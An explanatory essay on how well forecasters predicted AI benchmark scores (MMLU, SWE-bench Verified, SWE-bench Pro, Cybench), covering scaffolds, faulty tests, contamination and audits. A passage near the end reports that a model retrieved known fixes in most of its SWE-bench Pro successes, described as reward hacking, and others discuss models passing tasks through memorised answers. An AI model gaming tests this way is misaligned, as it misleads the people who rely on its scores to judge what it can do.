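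Gemini Ultra reached 90.04% that December, more than six months before the deadline. The superforecasters had given about a one-in-twenty chance to a level that the record reached early. Metaculus' median was close, or slightly low if another model scored higher before the end of June. The Metaculus forecasters had another year of information, including GPT-4's score, so the comparison is weak evidence of which group had better judgement.

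Metaculus later showed a median of 94.6%, probably for June 2025, the last date in the series. Around that score, faulty questions begin to limit even a perfect solver. To score much higher, a model has to guess what the writers of unclear questions meant or have seen the official answers. Further increases in the record score are therefore weak evidence of greater subject knowledge, and forecasters should expect them to slow.

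### The MMLU competency question

On 28 September 2020, Metaculus user isinlor asked when AI would achieve "competency" on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The question was due to stay open until the end of 2040. In two readings, the median community forecast was in the second half of 2025.

If competency meant an average of 90% by any method, Gemini Ultra reached it in December 2023, more than a year and a half before either median forecast. The forecasters may have meant a stricter test.

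The question's title closely matches the MMLU condition in Metaculus' general AI question, which also refers to competency in diverse fields of expertise. It may therefore have had the same two requirements, 90% on average and 75% in every subject. If so, Ultra's average was not enough, and a model would also need 75% in virology. Because of MMLU's mistakes, a model that answered every virology question correctly would score below 75%. It would have to reproduce some of those mistakes to pass, unless Metaculus accepted a corrected set of questions or did not require a full list of subject scores.

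The forecasts were also widely spread. When the question had 86 forecasters, the middle half of their forecast ran from November 2024 to September 2026, with a median of 28 July 2025. With 90 forecasters, isinlor's question had a median of 21 November 2025 and a 6.7% chance of a date after 2039. It would be strange to expect AI to need another 14 years to learn the material, so some forecasters may have thought that the faulty questions would keep AI from ever reaching the threshold, or that nobody would ever publish the scores needed to resolve the question.

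Metaculus dropped the 75% minimum from the general AI question, a requirement that a model with perfect knowledge would have failed. Longterm Wiki's copy of Ånestrand's February 2025 post still quotes the minimum. Forecasts from that time may have been later only because of this requirement, so a shift in the median between early 2025 and early 2026 does not necessarily reflect a new view of AI progress.

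## Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified for the end of 2025

Forecasters underestimated the record MMLU scores of 2022 and 2023, but they overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score for the end of 2025. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method to predict a best score of 87% for January 2026. In a survey of 421 people by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, the median forecast for 31 December 2025 was 88%. The best score on that date was 80.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

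Both groups made their forecasts by February 2025 and missed by 6 and 7 points, which is respectable almost a year ahead. Both were much further off on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while the survey was almost exactly right about two other benchmarks.

### Predicting a score from a release date

Pimpale and colleagues predict a benchmark score in two steps, using Chatbot Arena ratings as the intermediate measure. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

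1. Take the frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model beats on rating, and fit a straight line to their ratings by release date.
2. Take all models with both a rating and a benchmark score, and fit a logistic curve that converts one into the other.

In symbols:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The fit determines the constants c, d, e and f. The first step uses only frontier models because the aim is to predict the best model at a given date. The second also uses weaker models, on the assumption that the same curve applies to all of them.

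Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in their own scaffold. Only 14 of these have a rating in their data table, and only seven of the 14 are on the frontier, from GPT-3.5 to o1. Refitting both steps to that table gives a rise of about 77 rating points a year and a rating of about 1400 for the best model of January 2026. The second step is then roughly:

log-odds of the score = 0.013 × (rating − 1388)

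A rating of 1400 gives log-odds of 0.16, or 54%, which matches the forecast in the paper for a model in a simple scaffold.

The trend line is based on only seven points, and one of them, GPT-3.5, is 20 months older than the next. Leaving it out lowers the forecast to 49%. The second step is also imprecise. The curve predicts about 20% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33%, and about 18% for GPT-4o mini, which scored 8%. People who vote on Chatbot Arena mostly judge answers in a conversation, so their votes are only a rough guide to how well a model repairs software.

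Before making these forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on the 38 models and six benchmarks described earlier. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the next. They then repeated this, fitting to the oldest two groups and then the oldest three. The errors below are for the whole prediction and cover only frontier models, whereas those reported earlier were for converting a known rating or other measure into a score.

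| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |

The best method uses the general factor, but it requires scores for every model on the same set of benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which uses public release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings, because almost every leading model has both.

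The backtest was easier than the real forecast. It used 38 open models released within about a year and a half of each other, so each test looked only a few months ahead. None of the six benchmarks required a model to work through a long task with tools, which SWE-bench does require.

### Low and high elicitation

The paper has two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified because scaffolds affect the score so much. The low-elicitation forecast is for a simple scaffold that gives the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stops it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 33% of the tasks with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. For the high-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues combined their own results with scores from public leaderboards.

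The forecasts in the abstract for January 2026 are 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The paper's list of contributions gives 55% and 85%, but the results section and the refit above match the abstract.

The low-elicitation forecast was more than 22 points too low, over twice the typical error in the backtest. Vals AI tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and both scored 76.4%. The maintainers of SWE-bench used the same kind of scaffold in their own test, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

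Some of that gap may come from differences between the scaffolds, since a limit of 50 messages would cut off many of the long runs that recent models need. But Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for the rise of reasoning models, which made up very little of their data.

The high-elicitation forecast erred in the opposite direction. The two forecasts imply that a good scaffold would add 33 points in January 2026, slightly more than the 29 points it added for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The actual difference for Claude Opus 4.5 was between 4 and 5 points, based on the 80.9% reported in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* and the model's scores in the minimal scaffold. By late 2025, models could apparently do on their own much of what elaborate scaffolds had done for earlier models, such as writing a test and retrying after a failure.

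The way Pimpale and colleagues combined the data may have made this error worse. If the weaker models had only simple-scaffold scores while the stronger ones also had leaderboard scores, part of the gain from better scaffolds would be attributed to the stronger models' higher ratings. The fitted curve would then be too steep, and its predictions for future models would be too high.

If they had instead started from the 54% forecast and added the 1.20 in log-odds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained from a good scaffold, they would have predicted 80%, which is almost exactly right. But this would have been luck, because the starting figure was far too low and the scaffold's benefit far too large.

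### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It recruited respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, and attracted people who expected fast progress. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less.

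Epoch AI analysed the answers jointly with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each median below is the middle value of the respondents' central forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score shown at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
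| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means no improvement on the code the model is given, and 1 matches a reference solution by a human expert. The 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had published a score for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have done better, so the close match between forecast and result may partly reflect missing evaluations.

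For OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and described the forecast as fairly close. It later corrected the result to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from about 6 points to nearly 13. OSWorld's maintainers also replaced or revised most of the tasks in July 2025, after the survey, so respondents were forecasting scores on a somewhat different test.

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, which has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low, equivalent to eight tasks. Pimpale and colleagues also underestimated the score, forecasting 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation.

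### The forecasters' reasons

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, so their reasons may not represent those of the other several hundred. For SWE-bench Verified, one argument was that developers would work hard to raise their scores. Anthropic often lists this benchmark first in its model announcements, and some developers have staff whose job is to improve their results on it. Respondents also expected reasoning models to be particularly good at the benchmark's tasks.

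These are good reasons to expect the score to rise, but we can't tell from them how far it will rise. Developers had the same incentives in 2024, so an extrapolation from that year's scores already includes some of their effect, and raising the forecast further because of those incentives can count that effect twice.

Some respondents pointed out that benchmark scores follow an S-curve and rise quickly once they reach the middle. On a logistic curve, the gain in points for a small improvement in log-odds is:

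gain in points ≈ 100 × p × (1 − p) × gain in log-odds

An increase of 0.1 in log-odds raises the score most when p is 50%, by 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 points at 72% and 1.1 at 88%. If SWE-bench Verified started at 72%, it was already past the steepest part of the curve. The S-curve argument was stronger for Cybench, which was at 35% and about to enter the steep part. Yet respondents underestimated Cybench and overestimated SWE-bench.

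Many respondents thought developers might avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests could attract attention from regulators. The concern is sensible, but high scores would stay unpublished only if every leading developer and every outside tester withheld them, and a single published score of 82% was enough to settle the question.

Others described Cybench as difficult without using the trend in earlier scores. Difficulty alone is a weak guide to the future score, because scores on a hard benchmark can still rise quickly. Comparing the forecast with the rate of progress on similar tests would have been a better check. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that o1 scored 23% and o3 58% on OpenAI's own collection of professional hacking tasks. That is a rise of about 1.5 in log-odds from one model to the next, whereas the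 survey's median forecast implied a rise of only 1.1 on Cybench in a year.

### The effect of an outdated baseline

The survey's organisers showed respondents the best current score for each benchmark, and some of these figures were wrong or soon out of date. For Cybench, they gave 35%, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured o1 at 45%.

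The median forecast of 62% implied a gain of 1.11 in log-odds from the 35% baseline. Adding the same gain to a 45% baseline gives 71%. If respondents were reasoning from the displayed score, the outdated baseline accounts for about 9 of the 20 points by which their forecast was too low, and expecting too little progress accounts for the other 11.

The survey opened with a SWE-bench Verified baseline of 55%. The best score on the public leaderboard rose to 62.2% during December, then OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3, and the organisers updated the baseline several weeks into the survey. Of the 413 people on the final ranking, 138 made their forecasts before the o3 announcement and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

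Binksmith and colleagues say that the new baseline, o3's 71.7%, was the best of five attempts, while the survey counted only scores from a single attempt. By that rule, the correct baseline at the end of 2024 was about 62%. Ånestrand's estimate of o3's APPS score also started from 71.7%, so it may be somewhat too high.

The forecast depends heavily on the baseline. The median of 88% is 1.06 above 71.7% in log-odds, and the table shows the result of adding that gain to each possible baseline.

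| Baseline | Source | Forecast after a gain of 1.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | First figure shown | 78% |
| 62.2% | Best leaderboard score, end of December 2024 | 83% |
| 71.7% | o3, best of five attempts | 88% |

A forecaster who expected the same progress but started from a valid score would have predicted 83%, only 2 points above the result. We can't tell how many respondents reasoned this way, because the 88% combines forecasts from people who saw different figures. Epoch AI notes that some of the lower forecasts started from 55%, so the old baseline probably lowered the overall median.

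FrontierMath is a clearer example, because Epoch AI compared the forecasts made before and after o3's announcement, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The overall median of 40% was less than a point from the result because the two groups erred in opposite directions. If the survey had closed in mid-December, before the announcement, the forecasts would have looked poor.

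OpenAI measured the 24% FrontierMath score that respondents saw, while Epoch AI measured the final score of 40.7%. In Epoch AI's tests, o3's highest score was closer to 18.7%. Respondents who started from 24% would therefore have tended to predict too high a score even if they judged the rate of progress correctly.

### Why SWE-bench Verified scores stopped at 81%

Flawed tasks may partly explain why the forecast was too high. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks have errors, which would put the maximum score between 90% and 95%. Pimpale and colleagues set the top of their curve at 100%. Scaling their 87% forecast to a maximum of 92.5% gives about 80%, although a proper correction would refit the whole curve.

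However, survey respondents had mostly allowed for a ceiling near 90%, and the best model was still about 10 points below it. Epoch AI also found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model in its own runs, about 6 points above the best single model's score.

The 87% counts only tasks that models had solved so far, so later models could score higher. It also overstates what any one of those models could do. Suppose 20 models each have an independent 5% chance of solving a task. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, so the task will probably count as solved even though each model nearly always fails it.

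Results by difficulty suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 was still failing many tasks because they were hard. In the Vals AI tests, it resolved 88% of the tasks that would take a human under 15 minutes, 75% of those that would take 15 minutes to an hour, and 40% of those that would take one to four hours. If faulty tests were the main cause of its failures and affected all tasks equally, these rates would be much closer together. More than half of its failures were in the middle group.

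By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had resolved 90% of the one-to-four-hour tasks and 97% of the whole benchmark in the same scaffold. The limit in late 2025 was therefore not fixed, even if part of the later gain came from models having seen the answers. The audits of SWE-bench address this problem.

Developers' release schedules also affect how accurate a forecast turns out to be. Insidejob, a site that compiles benchmark results, lists a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In log-odds, that is a bigger rise in under five months than the rise on SWE-bench Verified in all of 2025. If a survey had asked about the end of April instead of the end of December, its median forecast would have been too low unless respondents had added at least 6 points for the extra four months.

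Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when the score would reach 90%. Their central estimate for high elicitation was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. This was accurate to within a month or so, although their score forecast for January was 6 points too high. For low elicitation, they predicted January 2028, but models in the Vals AI scaffold passed 90% at least 16 months earlier.

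### Comparing the two methods

If its high-elicitation figures are the right ones to compare, the statistical forecast was 1 point closer than the survey on SWE-bench Verified and 4 points closer on Cybench. Two results are too few to rank the methods, and the 1-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than the 2-point gap between the two sets of figures in the paper by Pimpale and colleagues.

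Both methods were clearly more accurate than assuming no change, which would have missed by almost 19 points on SWE-bench Verified (from a baseline of 62.2%) and by 37 points on Cybench (from the correct baseline of 45%). This is a low standard, but beating it shows that the forecasts contained useful information about the size of the gains.

The two methods also erred in the same direction on both benchmarks, so averaging them would not have helped much. Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2025, 12 forecasters on Metaculus predicted 89.3%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), its scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. These forecasters all had the same recent scores, including the rapid gains of late 2024, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

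In October 2025, traders on the Manifold market *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gave a 59% chance that the best score would be between 75% and 85%, and a 36% chance that it would be above 85%.

The survey offers a little evidence about how well respondents judged their uncertainty. They could add an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the 146 valid intervals contained the result, compared with 70% of the 130 for Cybench. The average over the five benchmarks was 81%, close to the target. But there were only five outcomes, and progress in general AI capability tends to affect them all, so the hundreds of intervals amount to far fewer independent tests.

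One year's result also cannot identify the cause of an error. Three corrections would have brought the SWE-bench Verified forecasts close to 80.9%. Using a single-attempt baseline in the survey gives 83%, and either lowering the ceiling or fixing the scaffold's benefit in the statistical method gives 80%. The scaffold correction relies on a benefit that had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, and later scores of 97% cast doubt on the lower ceiling. The baseline correction has the best support, because the survey's own rules excluded the 71.7% figure before anyone knew the result.

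## What SWE-bench scores measured and why OpenAI dropped them

The best reported SWE-bench score rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 97.0% in July 2026, but the test changed several times during that period. The 71.7% baseline in the AI Digest survey, o3's best of five attempts, reflected one such change. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because it had found that some tests reject correct solutions and that leading models had seen some of the answers in training.

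### From 2% to 97%

| Date | Model | Tasks | Scaffold and attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Claude 2 | Full set (2,294) | Keyword search, one answer | 1.96% |
| Mar 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Full set | SWE-agent | 12.47% |
| Aug 2024 | Best public entry | Full set | Varies | 20% |
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified (500) | Best of several public scaffolds | 33.2% |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | Anthropic's | 49.0% |
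| Dec 2024 | o3 | Verified | OpenAI's, best of five attempts | 71.7% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Verified | Anthropic's | 72.5% |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 477 of the 500 | OpenAI's | 74.9% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | Anthropic's | 80.9% |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | Anthropic's | 93.9% |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | Minimal scaffold, outside tester | 97.0% |

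The first score was so low partly because Claude 2 couldn't explore the code. Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick files for the prompt, and the model had to write its edit in one go. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search still missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. When the researchers gave Claude 2 the right files, its score rose to 4.8%.

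Letting the model explore the code with SWE-agent made a much bigger difference. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the full set with the keyword search and, according to SWE-bench's website, 12.47% with SWE-agent. The model and the tasks were the same, so the scaffold accounts for nearly all of the gain.

Scores rose again with the move to SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o's roughly doubled. Removing unfair tasks explains at least part of the increase. OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty and found that scores rose within those groups too, so the increase did not come only from easier tasks.

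The climb from 1.96% to 97.0% is 7.4 in log-odds. SWE-agent added 2.4 for GPT-4 Turbo, and the new task set added about 1 for GPT-4o. A little under half of the climb could therefore have happened without better models. This split is rough because a scaffold can help one model much more than another.

The most recent gains are easier to interpret because Vals AI ran all its models on the full 500 tasks, and ran most of the models in the same command-line scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. In that scaffold, GPT-5 scored 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 76.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 88.6% and Claude Opus 5 97.0%. The log-odds rose by 2.7 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, which came out less than a year apart, so either the models became much better at repairing software or they had memorized more of the answers.

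### One model with several scores

Anthropic's reported score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.5 points above the Vals AI result. For GPT-5 the gap is 5.9 points, some of which may come from the 23 tasks OpenAI left out. Developers often left out tasks because some are hard to run reliably. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks, for example, but later fixed the problems and used all 500.

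The effect of leaving out tasks depends on how many there are and how the model would have done on them:

change in score = share left out × (score on tasks kept − score on tasks left out)

OpenAI left out 4.6% of the tasks. GPT-5's score on the full 500 would have been between 71.5%, if it had failed all the omitted tasks, and about 76%, if it had passed them all. The omission can therefore explain at most 3.4 points of the 5.9-point gap. It could also have determined whether GPT-5 held the record, because its reported 74.9% was only 0.4 points above the previous best.

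Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, which probably has little effect on scores. It could raise a score by 3.2 points if a model solved every other task and none of those. But models had already solved 11 of the 16 in other runs, and leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses 50 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on it in one run and 68% in another, so a forecaster who saw only one of those runs could be off by the equivalent of a model generation.

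Scaffolds still affect the scores of recent models, but a company's own tool doesn't always produce the higher score. In the Vals AI tests, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored slightly lower in Anthropic's Claude Code (85.8%) than in mini-SWE-agent (88.6%). The commercial tools cost less than half as much per task and finished in about a quarter of the time, so they may have stopped work on unsolved tasks earlier.

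Testers also change their scaffolds. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, which raised scores significantly, so it retested its most important models. A trend line that combined results from before and after the upgrade would show a false jump in capability.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the scaffold. Suppose a model always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves 20%, and solves each of the other 20% half the time. On average, it scores 70% with one attempt, 77.5% if any of three attempts can succeed, and 62.5% if all three must succeed. SWE-bench's maintainers explain that the public leaderboard includes systems that write several edits and choose one to submit. These systems get much of the benefit of several attempts, although they officially make only one.

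Mixing scores from different testers can hide progress. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) fitted a trend to 14 SWE-bench Verified scores and found that the odds of resolving a task grew about 5.8-fold a year. The data combine OpenAI's own score for GPT-5 with an independent score of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 appears only 2 points better. The difference is 6 points if both scores come from the developers and 7 if both come from Vals AI. The series also starts with a developer's score and ends with independent ones, so the true growth was, if anything, faster.

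### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress seemed to have slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tests explained the slowdown. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

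| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault | 56 | 40.6% |

A test is too narrow if it requires a detail that isn't in the task description. One task is to make pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, use type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The tests import a function called get_annotation, but the description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that calls its function something else fails immediately.

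A test is too wide if it checks for work that isn't in the task description. In a task from the algebra library SymPy, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The description given to the model covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so a model can do exactly what it was asked and still fail.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The 59.4% share among the audited tasks doesn't apply to the other 362, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were difficult for o3, and those are the most likely to have faulty tests.

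OpenAI concluded that the faults made these tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or human. Yet Claude Opus 5 later failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in the Vals AI test, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of the hidden requirements may have been easier to guess than the reviewers thought, or the model may have already seen the original fixes.

### Signs that models had seen the answers

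OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests require a new setting in the web framework Django, edit_only, that the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added the setting around version 4.1, which the model could have learned from the release notes.

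Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than the record score rose over the previous six months. OpenAI did not show, however, that memorization explained all 31.

To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task. GPT-5 was given the task description, the original fix and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific information the responses contained. OpenAI also checked the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had revealed the answer in its prompts, and reviewed the published examples by hand.

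All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks:

- **GPT-5.2** wrote the exact fix for a Django login problem after seeing the task's ID and part of one sentence from its description.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the file and function changed in a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** got only the ID of another Django task. It gave details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

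This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many each model could recall, and the evidence doesn't show how much recall helped. Django's current code is public and contains the fixes, so any model trained on that code will have seen many of the fixes even if it never saw SWE-bench.

An early check had found little sign of contamination. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after 2023, reasoning that a model would do better on the older ones if it had memorised later versions of the code. Claude 2, when given the right files, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. With scores that low, though, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

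Some results from mid-2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, scored 86.0% on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests, above GPT-5.5. It may have been trained well on similar repair work, or it may have seen more of the answers, and we can't tell which from the score.

### Scores above the ceiling

Suppose 50 of the 500 tasks, or 10%, cannot be passed legitimately. A perfect solver then scores 90%. A model that scores 95% has passed 475 tasks, including at least 25 that it should have failed.

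Unless somebody repairs the tasks first, anyone who forecasts 95% on this benchmark is therefore predicting that models will memorise answers, guess hidden requirements or find some other way past the tests. A forecaster who meant that a model would solve 95% of the fair tasks should have predicted 85.5%.

A score of 95% is still informative about the model. Even if it passed all 50 of the impossible tasks, it must have passed 425 of the 450 fair ones, or 94.4%. But memory may have helped on the fair tasks as well. The 10% estimate may instead be too high, because people who label a task impossible are judging what a solver could work out.

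The same calculation for OpenAI's audit gives a ceiling of 83.6% if all 82 faulty tasks are impossible and the rest are fair. This fits well with scores stalling near 81%, but reported scores reached 94% and 97% in the following months. A forecaster who had treated 83.6% as a firm limit would have badly underestimated them.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's contamination test had found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

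The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* warned against the switch, based on an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that tests hardly checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer. A bug had made a program's "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the tasks for closer review. AI agents then examined those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The unflagged tasks may also contain faults.

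The tasks OpenAI counts as broken include some whose tests are too weak, which a model can pass with an incomplete solution. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review put it at 4.1%. Leaving those tasks out of the broken total gives a ceiling between 75% and 77%, rather than the ceiling of about 70% described by Hyrax (2026), a software vendor.

Even that is below the best score OpenAI cites, 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. A model with that score failed about 144 tasks, so by the engineers' count it passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes may have come from looking up answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes, and Hyrax reports that the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the testers restricted access.

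Scores on SWE-bench Pro also vary with the tester. In September 2026, Morph listed a developer-reported record of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, while the leader on Scale AI's standardised leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had 61.5%. Because these are different models, the gap can't be attributed to the set-up alone. The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.4 when it ran the model in OpenAI's Codex tool. Developers' scores can evidently be repeated if the tester uses the same scaffold.

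OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike both benchmarks. Its GPT-5.2 was slightly behind Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and in July 2026 its GPT-5.6 Sol was 15 points behind Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro. But OpenAI published evidence against its own model in the first audit, and others had reached similar conclusions about SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

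### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a fair test checks only whether the software behaves correctly. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review AI-written proposed changes ("PRs") and reported the results in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

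Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers approve on 34% of tasks scores 50%.

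Even after this adjustment, the approval rate was only about 32% on average, while the models' changes passed the tests on about 56% of tasks. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass. Reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because a human programmer normally gets comments and can revise the work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But METR also made the comparison easier for the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although a real project would usually require them.

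METR's reviewers also looked at some changes that had failed the tests, and among 27 tasks they found only one in which the tests had rejected a change they would have accepted. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding of 82 tasks with serious faults, because OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had wrongly rejected a particular change. A model's change can be wrong even when the task's tests are unfair.

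Newer models also score low on Senior SWE-Bench, which grades solutions for quality as well as correctness (Snorkel AI, 2026). Snorkel AI calls solutions that meet this standard "tasteful". Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the three models tied for first place, each met it on only 34.7% of the tasks, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.5. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 82.6% to 96.2%, which in log-odds is about seven times the gain on Senior SWE-Bench.

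### Evidence of real progress

Newer models in METR's sample still did better on both measures. The share of tasks on which models passed the tests rose by roughly 28 points a year, and the adjusted approval rate rose by about 18 points a year. The difference of about 10 points a year is uncertain, and it is no longer statistically significant if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

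The strongest evidence comes from tasks whose answers did not exist when the models were trained. DeepSWE, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, uses problems and tests that people wrote for it. In one problem, the model must add a feature to a programming language so that users can select every second or third item in a list. Solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those for SWE-bench Pro, and the problem descriptions are short. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. Memorised fixes cannot explain those scores, which fit with models' growing ability to complete longer software tasks.

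DeepSWE also separates models that score similarly on SWE-bench Verified. In the Vals AI tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.0% on Verified, 7.6 points below GPT-5.5, which came out about four months later. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3 Flash solved 5% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 70%. Gemini 3 Flash is a smaller and cheaper kind of model, so the gap is not purely progress over time. But a forecaster who started from its 5% and assumed that the log-odds would rise by the same amount on both benchmarks would have predicted about 8% for GPT-5.5.

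## Time horizons estimated from a few frontier models

Every benchmark described so far has a maximum score, and the best models eventually get close to it. METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum because METR can always add longer tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human takes, not how long the model runs.

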